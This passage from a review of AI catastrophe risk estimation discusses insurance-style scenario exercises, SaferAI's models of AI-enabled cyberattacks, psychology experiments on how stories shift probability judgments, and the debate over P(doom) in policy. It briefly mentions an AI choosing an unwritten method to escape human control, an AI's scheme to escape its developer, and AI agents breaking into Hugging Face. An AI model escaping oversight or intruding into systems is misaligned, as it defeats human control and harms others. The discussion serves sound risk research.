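The main reason given for keeping the two groups apart is that underwriters who didn't write a story can doubt it. Suppose a team writes about a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If the writers estimate that it happens once in 100 years, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. If sceptical underwriters estimate once in a million years, the expected loss is $10 million a year, so even a frightening story adds little to the total.

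Separating the teams doesn't help if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. One exaggerated estimate could push the total past a "red line" at which a regulator would delay or ban AI. The paper's model implies that this is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to average it with. It also implies that someone who ignored the exercise might then make a better decision. The model also relies on the untested assumption that the two groups' judgments are independent. Underwriters have to read the story before they estimate the risk, and a gripping story might influence them too.

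The authors recommend working on several kinds of risk at once, because going over the same kind repeatedly can leave the exercise without fresh approaches. They would continue as long as the expected gain from another round exceeds the cost of writing another story and estimating its risk. They would have the organisers publish each story with its estimates. But terrorists could learn from published stories, and an AI trying to escape human control could choose a method that nobody had written about. Some stories might have to stay secret, and then fewer people could check them.

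### Pricing without a loss history

The details that help underwriters estimate a loss make its frequency harder to interpret. The probability of a bomb at one corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. A useful frequency has to cover a whole class of similar events, and somebody has to define that class. Suppose a radioactive bomb goes off in the centre of an American city once every 500 years, 50 cities are equally likely targets, and each attack costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year for the whole class but only $400,000 for Atlanta. If underwriters give the figure for Atlanta and decision-makers take it as the figure for the whole class, the estimate is too low by a factor of 50. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details of a story matter for judging its severity and frequency, but leave the question open.

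Insurers' willingness to sell terrorism cover reveals little about whether they know how often attacks will happen, because the government takes the largest losses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, about 78% of eligible customers bought the cover in 2019, at about 1.7% of total premiums. Some policies include it at no extra charge. Once an insurer has paid its deductible, a government programme takes on 80% of its further losses and caps everyone's combined payments at $100 billion a year.

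Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. In the 1950s many American politicians and insurance executives considered it uninsurable. A government study of three accident scenarios estimated property damage at between $500,000 and $7 billion, and in 1957 Congress set up an insurance system with limits on liability. A 1975 study was the first to estimate the probability of a reactor meltdown systematically. It found that accidents were more likely than people had believed but would do less harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still asks experts for some of its estimates, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out. But hackers, unlike reactors, can adapt to new defences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that models built on past attacks quickly go out of date for this reason.

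Commercial models of cyberattacks do estimate frequency. The Treasury used one to simulate a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, on a large email provider whose customers held policies from 23 small insurers. Across 10,000 simulated years, the insurers' losses averaged $20.5 million a year. They exceeded $51.6 million about once in 20 years and $1.7 billion about once in 1,000 years. Only about ten simulated years would be that bad. More simulations would make the $1.7 billion estimate more stable, but they wouldn't add evidence about real attacks.

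Insurers are wary of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of policies that exclude it, and argues that insurers lack the data on frequency and severity that all pricing requires. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that cover worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but it treats catastrophes such as loss of control separately, as something that ordinary AI insurance won't cover.

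Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, call for the government to run the terrorism exercise for AI. They note that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond each year and that the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They also argue that the discipline of underwriting would calm excessive fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. The existing exercise can't do that, because insurers only estimate what an attack would cost if it happened. An exact copy for AI would produce a list of large losses without showing which ones deserve attention.

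### SaferAI's nine cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate both frequency and loss. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to elite government hackers stealing secrets. Each model has the same form:

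expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers split the chance that an attack succeeds into steps, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it. They take the steps from a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did. They draw the result as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others.

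The invented figures below, for an attack with five equally difficult steps, show how small advantages from AI add up.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that each step succeeds | 55% | 60% |
| Chance that all five succeed | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $50 million | $140 million |

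No row of inputs rises by more than a quarter, but the expected harm nearly triples.

For the figures without AI, Murray and colleagues used police reports, security companies' data and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. To estimate how AI of a given ability would change each figure, they measured ability by the hardest task an AI could complete on two hacking benchmarks, and asked experts what that implied for real attacks. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each figure, these experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed and revised their answers.

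This required up to 50 estimates from each expert for just one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight models, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation then turned the ranges into a distribution of annual harm. In each run, the computer drew every figure from one expert's ranges. This avoided the main problem with Bates's survey, in which the computer mixed different people's answers.

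### What the models found

In seven of the nine models, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and the increase was largest for the amateurs' fraudulent emails. The estimated harm was higher still with a future AI that could complete every task on both benchmarks. The increases came mostly from additional attackers in some models, and mostly from attacks becoming more likely to succeed or more damaging in others.

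In the remaining two models, elite espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the harm. Claude mentioned in its explanations that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues think that part of the drop came from the way Claude gave its ranges. For quantities such as damage, they used a distribution with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6. Suppose that without AI the damage ranges from 0 to $20 million and is most likely to be $1 million, so the mean is $4 million. If an estimator then says that AI raises the most likely value to $1.5 million, but gives a range of only $1 million to $3 million, the mean falls to about $1.7 million. The estimator thinks a typical attack has become worse, but the model shows less harm because the new range excludes the small chance of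 a very expensive attack.

The model that both groups assessed shows how uncertain the totals are. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about 11 times smaller. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times Claude's. The mean of the human experts' distribution was also higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results because, as in Bates's survey, a few extreme results largely determine the average.

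The ranges generally widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some of the experts' answers also looked careless. One expert's estimate of a figure with AI was a third of the figure without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. Their models assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI. They also leave out improvements in defence, which probably makes the estimates too high. On the other hand, the researchers say their method handles rare, extremely expensive attacks poorly, and that nine scenarios don't add up to the world's total cyber risk.

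*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, asked experts only about worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. The experts' median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular new AI capability had become widely available. Their median estimate of expected yearly damage also rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. By the study's own account, its sample was small and the evidence patchy.

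SaferAI's project separates the story from the number less strictly than Carpenter and colleagues recommend. The researchers who wrote the scenarios also produced the baseline figures for the case without AI, and the experts saw those figures before making their own estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a finished model can bias a reviewer's judgment towards it.

The two projects also choose their stories differently. SaferAI favoured attacks that were already common and dropped those that seemed unrealistic, so it could estimate their frequency from past cases. *Dark Speculation* is meant for events that nobody has seen or even imagined, and SaferAI's method of multiplying a known rate doesn't work for these. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the rate without AI is zero, and any multiple of it is still zero. An underwriter would have to estimate the new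 rate from judgment alone.

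## Experiments on how stories change judgment and support for action

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how stories affect readers' probability estimates. This question matters as much for Carpenter and colleagues' underwriters as for LEAP's panelists. Other researchers have tested whether stories also change what people want governments to do.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would happen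 that year. The table shows the results, as well as those for a second question put to the forecasters and a question that 245 students answered in April 1982.

| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome and cause together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
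| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes it | 3.1% |

These are geometric means, which a few high answers can't dominate.

The forecasters gave the invasion and the break together more than three times the probability of the break alone, which violates the conjunction rule. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves.

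Tversky and Kahneman propose that people who read about a cause and an effect naturally judge how likely the effect would be if the cause happened. A break in relations seems quite likely after an invasion. That high conditional probability becomes an anchor, a starting point from which people don't adjust far enough. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break 30% of the time. The probability of both is 0.3%, but someone who starts from 30% and adjusts down may stop well above that.

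Answers to a question about heart attacks support this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it a higher number. Their average estimate for the second group was 45%. Other students estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their average was 59%. If the first students had misread their question as this one, their average should also have been about 59%. Their lower average suggests that the link between age and heart attacks raised their estimates, but not because they were answering a different question.

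Adding a cause has more effect when people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When the finding added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did.

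### Imagining and unpacking

An event can also seem more likely merely because someone has pictured it. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Also asking students to explain the imagined result made no difference, so the effect didn't depend on working out a cause.

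In his second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good one were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record.

Imagining something can affect behaviour too. In 1982 the psychologist W. L. Gregory and two colleagues reported an experiment in which some householders heard about the benefits of cable television and others imagined enjoying them. A few weeks later, 47.4% of those who had imagined using it subscribed, compared with 19.5% of those who had only heard about it. But they were imagining something pleasant that they could buy at once, whereas someone who imagines an AI catastrophe has no comparable purchase to make.

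Tversky later worked with Derek Koehler on support theory, which holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In a typical test, one group estimates the probability of a whole category and other groups estimate the probabilities of its parts, including a catch-all for anything not listed. The estimates for the parts tend to add up to more than the estimate for the whole, because a broad label doesn't bring all its members to mind. For example, someone might give "an AI catastrophe" 5%, but give 3% each to an engineered virus, an AI takeover and an automated war, and 1% to everything else, for a total of 10%.

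An earlier experiment by Tversky and Kahneman shows that the way a category is described can lead people to overlook many of its members. Students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and their median answer was 13.4. Others estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, although these words include all the seven-letter words ending in "ing".

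Unpacking an outcome into a list of ways it could happen should make it seem likelier, whether the list gives routes to disaster or, like Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories, routes to survival. This is another reason to break down both outcomes, as Soares proposed.

### Wording, pay and discussion

Critics of this research have mostly examined Tversky and Kahneman's most famous question. It describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In one version, 85% of students said Linda was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

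Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people who break the conjunction rule may be giving a sensible answer to a different question. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean "plausible" or "believable". The conjunction rule settles the mathematical question without the description of Linda, so people assume that the experimenter means something else. They asked 18 students in Munich to answer the Linda question and then paraphrase "probability" for someone with poor German. Fifteen broke the rule, and 12 of those gave no mathematical paraphrase.

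Asking for counts removes much of the ambiguity. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, instead of what percentage, the error rate fell from 65% to 25%. It fell to 11% when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute the drop to the clearer meaning of the words, while Tversky and Kahneman think counting helps people see one group as part of another. Either explanation is a reason to ask "In how many of 1,000 futures like ours does this happen?"

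People also make fewer conjunction errors when they are paid for correct answers or can discuss the question with others. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave the Linda question to 361 students. Some could earn $4 for the right answer, and some could discuss the question before answering individually.

| | No reward for the right answer | $4 for the right answer |
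|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% wrong | 33% wrong |
| In pairs | 48% wrong | 13% wrong |
| In groups of three | 26% wrong | 10% wrong |

Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is not a serious concern for economics. Their results are a good reason not to assume that a team of paid analysts will reason like a student answering a questionnaire alone.

These objections apply less well to the forecasters in Istanbul, who chose from a scale of percentages, which is hard to read as a scale of plausibility. Offering money doesn't always prevent the error either. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of red and green die rolls. The instructions didn't mention probability. One sequence was the same as another with an extra roll added at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students playing for real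 money, 65% chose the longer one because its mix of colours looked more typical of the die.

Discussion helped Charness's students because they had both statements in front of them, and one person could point out that the second included the first. A panel that reads a single AI scenario has nothing to compare it with, so its members could discuss it for hours without noticing that they had given it a higher probability than they would have given the same outcome by any route. To catch the error, someone has to ask them for both the probability of the scenario and the probability of the outcome.

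### When a story corrects an estimate

The two answers in Istanbul conflict, so at least one was wrong. The group that read about Poland may have answered too high, or the other group may have forgotten about Poland and answered too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't show which group was wrong, because both had thought the events very unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman describe the conjunction error as part of a wider tendency to overestimate what comes easily to mind, underestimate what doesn't, or both.

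A story can therefore improve an estimate by supplying a cause that the reader had overlooked. Suppose a reader knows of three separate ways for an AI project to end in disaster, each with a 1% chance, and so puts the risk at 3%. A story describes a fourth way, which really has a 2% chance. A reader who adds this 2% reaches the correct total of 5%. But if the story is so gripping that the reader gives the fourth way a 10% chance, the estimate rises to 13%, which is 8 points too high and further from the correct total than the original 3%.

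This bias is hard to remove because stories about unfamiliar causes raise estimates most, and those causes are also the most likely to be missing from the estimates. Discounting every vivid story would therefore remove the correction as well as the exaggeration. It is more useful to ask whether the cause is new to the reader. A second story about a cause the reader has already counted should barely change the total, however well written it is.

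Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. A long plan can be more likely to fail than to succeed even if each step will probably work, because any step could go wrong. But no single story covers all the ways it could fail, so a reader who follows the plan from start to finish will probably expect it to succeed. A detailed story could therefore make people too worried if the plan is an AI's scheme to escape its developer, or too relaxed if it is the developer's scheme to contain the AI.

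### Feeling closer to a risk

A reader who thinks a disaster is more likely may still not support doing anything about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal stories change policy attitudes as well as feelings. One experiment was about cuts to American science funding and the other was about cyberattacks on satellites, so neither tested stories about AI catastrophe.

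The As-If Machine is a writing program that uses a language model. Participants answer questions about their lives, and the program writes the opening of a story in which the event affects them personally. They continue the story for six or seven minutes, and whenever they pause, the program suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore. In the experiment about science, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other experiment, they wrote about getting through a day following an attack on satellites.

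Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned 1,007 people in the first experiment and 894 in the second to one of three groups. One group used the program as described. Another read an expert-written story on the same subject, and the third used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the first group scored than each of the others, in standard deviations.

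| Compared with | Closeness, science | Closeness, satellites | Policy attitudes, science | Policy attitudes, satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

"Closeness" measured things such as how clearly people could imagine the effects on themselves and how relevant the subject felt. It rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more in the one about satellites. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 means the average user of the program scored higher than about 71% of the people who read the expert's story, and a difference of 0.16 means higher than about 56%.

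Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's attitudes to it. Participants who knew little about science funding also changed their attitudes more than those who knew it well. People often learned something new from the satellite story, such as how far card payments depend on satellites. This fits the idea that a story has more effect when it reveals an overlooked cause. But the researchers also used different attitude questions in the second experiment and didn't vary how firm people's opinions were, so their explanation remains a guess.

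Several participants thought a 14-month wait was unrealistic, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. The researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards and didn't ask how likely people thought the event was, so the experiments can't show whether the effects last or whether the stories raised anyone's estimate of the risk.

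A climate experiment found a similar gap between feelings and support for action. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a person in the future, or one that appeared to come from their own future child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity.

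### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes and then answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who also presented counterarguments. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the results for the 89 of about 180 attendees who answered both surveys.

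The median answer for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. This pattern would be expected if the event supplied arguments that the newcomers hadn't heard and the experts had already taken into account, but also if newcomers are easier to sway with any confident talk.

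Before the event, 93% of this self-selected audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That left little room for support to grow, although the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. There was no comparison group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic, and some people may have felt they should report more worry after hearing a speaker argue for it. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The audience's answers changed during one evening, but the results don't show whether the change lasted or how a less interested audience would respond.

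### Randomized tests of AI warnings

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna reports an experiment from an Oxford master's dissertation that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or, as a comparison group, no article. One article was frightening, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

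The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Nine percent of its readers rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the group that read nothing. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article tended to find it more credible and to think that regulation would work. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

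The article that worried people most was not clearly the best at winning support for regulation, perhaps because people want to know that a policy will help before they back it. But the study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Tabi Ward led a larger test of storytelling, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. In it, 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read a short story about a harm such as deepfakes or facial-recognition errors. Some versions followed one victim, and others gave statistics about the size of the problem. Both kinds increased concern, but the stories about one victim increased it more, and readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of an AI-designed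 nerve agent, the only invented event. None of the stories was about extinction, and the researchers measured concern but did not ask about policy.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK, participants stayed just as concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation after reading warnings of catastrophe. They generally worried more about those harms than about catastrophe.

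Campaigners have drawn practical conclusions from this preference for nearer harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), written by people who work in advocacy and campaigning, tested messages on 1,063 people and reports that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. The consultancy Engagious, in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with current problems, then discussing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and leaving catastrophe until last. Its evidence comes from focus groups, so it can't show that this order works better than another. Warnings of catastrophe can still have an effect even if they rank last among several themes, since all of Johanna's articles were about catastrophe and all of them increased support for regulation.

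A story can also raise the probability people give to something it doesn't describe. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a LessWrong post, reports an experiment in which some participants read that an AI development threatened their country and had to decide whether to authorise a military strike. Their average probabilities for US-China cooperation over the next 100 years were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than those of people who hadn't read the story. For example, they gave a 19% chance of a robust joint pause in AI development, compared with 13%. Perhaps the danger made them think of reasons to cooperate. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, which means chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in 25. The experiment should therefore be repeated before anyone relies on it.

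None of these experiments gave people an expert's probability of extinction or a long, dated story like *AI 2027*. The nearest test of an expert forecast is about jobs. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang told three randomly chosen groups of Americans that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. They told a fourth group nothing about timing. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read the forecasts expected automation somewhat sooner and, when the three groups were combined, worried slightly more about unemployment. Their views on policy, including limits on automation, hardly changed.

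## The argument that these probabilities should not guide policy

Whether a forecast frightens voters is a separate question from whether it is a good guide for a government. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, writes that the term P(doom) is "suddenly mainstream" and quotes Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Harford jokingly suggests that people who find the question too complicated "just make up a number".

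In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already made a detailed case against using such numbers. They object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify burdensome policies, especially ones that restrict people's freedom. They do not object to the forecasts as academic research, and they accept that companies may find them helpful.

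### Past cases, theories and track records

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to similar past events, to a theory of how the event would happen, or to a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers rely on past accidents among similar drivers, and a different comparison group might change their estimate by only about 20%. The choice of group matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose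 control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI are models that compare the computing power of machines with that of the human brain. These models rest on much weaker assumptions, and they address when powerful AI will arrive, not whether people will control it.

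That leaves the forecaster's judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. In their view, a good record on other questions doesn't help much. Few people would believe a prediction that aliens will land within a year just because the forecaster had called several elections correctly. The near-zero correlation between accuracy and risk estimates in the tournament fits this argument.

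### Scoring rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of everything they are asked about. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that it never reports less than 1%, so it gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and F and G answer different sets of questions.

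F is better, but only one question in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and even there the difference in score is tiny. If G's lowest answer is ε, F's average advantage is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is proportional to ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Luck affects every answer much more than that. The number of questions needed to tell F from G therefore grows roughly as follows:

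logarithmic score: 1/ε⁴, or about 100 million questions when ε is 1%

Brier score: 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion

These numbers are so large partly because of how the test is set up. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real odds are one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Organisers could therefore detect a general habit of overestimating the chances of rare events. But someone who passed that test could still be badly wrong about AI, so the argument from missing comparison cases is stronger than the argument from scoring.

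They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Among AI safety researchers, a high P(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Scoring rules may also raise estimates, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. A forecaster who gives equal weight to one in a million and 1% does best by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which looks like the high end of the range. This last point is a weak objection, though, because the average is the right number for someone who has to make a single choice, as with the badly wired house.

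### Reasons the public can accept

The political part of the argument doesn't depend on how large the errors are. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would hurt the companies and researchers who use those models, and officials would owe them an explanation. Citing a forecast of 10% would count as an explanation only if the forecasters could explain the number.

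Numbers can also fail as a way of communicating. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would require a figure about a thousand times lower to call that optimism. They think experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that merely collect researchers' guesses, which conflicts with Grace's defence of her survey.

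Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of economic effects and of AI's performance on tests, because forecasters can build a relevant record on these questions. Even then, a forecast's usefulness depends on how the question defines its terms. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by scores on graduate exams.

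### Why the estimates spread so widely

In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal tries to explain such differences.

One reason is that nothing keeps guesses about the probability of extinction within a reasonable range. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out 20 billion and probably anything under 10,000, but a guess about extinction could be wrong by a factor of a billion. People who make up both numbers will therefore disagree much more about extinction.

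Even for a well-studied threat such as terrorism, data are of limited help in estimating the chance of extinction. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a power law, with larger attacks being rarer. titotal extended that pattern to an attack that kills everyone and got a chance of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years, but advised readers not to take the estimate seriously. The recorded death tolls differ by a factor of about 1,000, and the calculation extends the pattern by another factor of 10 million. The power law's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the years, and that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion when the pattern is extended that far.

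Trying to seem humble can also cause large errors. titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%, treating his own ignorance as evidence that the event is fairly likely. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high.

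Groupthink can hide the spread in estimates without making anyone more accurate. If a respected thinker puts the risk from some new threat at 5%, others may start from that number, and 5% soon looks moderate. If the same person had said 0.1%, that might have looked moderate instead. The remaining reasons are the wording of questions, errors that build up over many steps, and familiar biases. Some of these biases raise estimates. For example, people remember films about killer robots, and safety researchers may like to think they are saving the world. Other biases lower estimates, such as the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present.

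titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. But most of the eight reasons apply to very low estimates as well as high ones. They don't support replacing a 10% risk with a negligible one.

### Why uncertainty doesn't favour doing nothing

In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, defended assigning probabilities to events with no close precedent. She argued that everybody who makes a decision about the future relies on a forecast, and that a word such as "negligible" is a forecast nobody can check. People also interpret such words very differently.

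Numbers make reasoning easier to inspect. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both consider the possibility that an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in 1,000 if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%. The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-1,000 risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Hickman missed this, but the error supports her case. Nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and might become worrying.

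Her best example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, the Metaculus forecast for an invasion before 2023 was 34%. It reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article denying that Russia would invade. The invasion began on 24 February. A government could have used those numbers to decide when to evacuate its embassy. But Russia had invaded neighbours before, and forecasters could watch its troops gather. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that giving a probability to a unique event isn't wrong in principle. They object that too little evidence supports the probabilities given for AI, and the Ukraine example doesn't answer that objection.

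Aryeh Englander raised a more difficult objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They had written that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked how anyone could be confident that a policy would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They had also said that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

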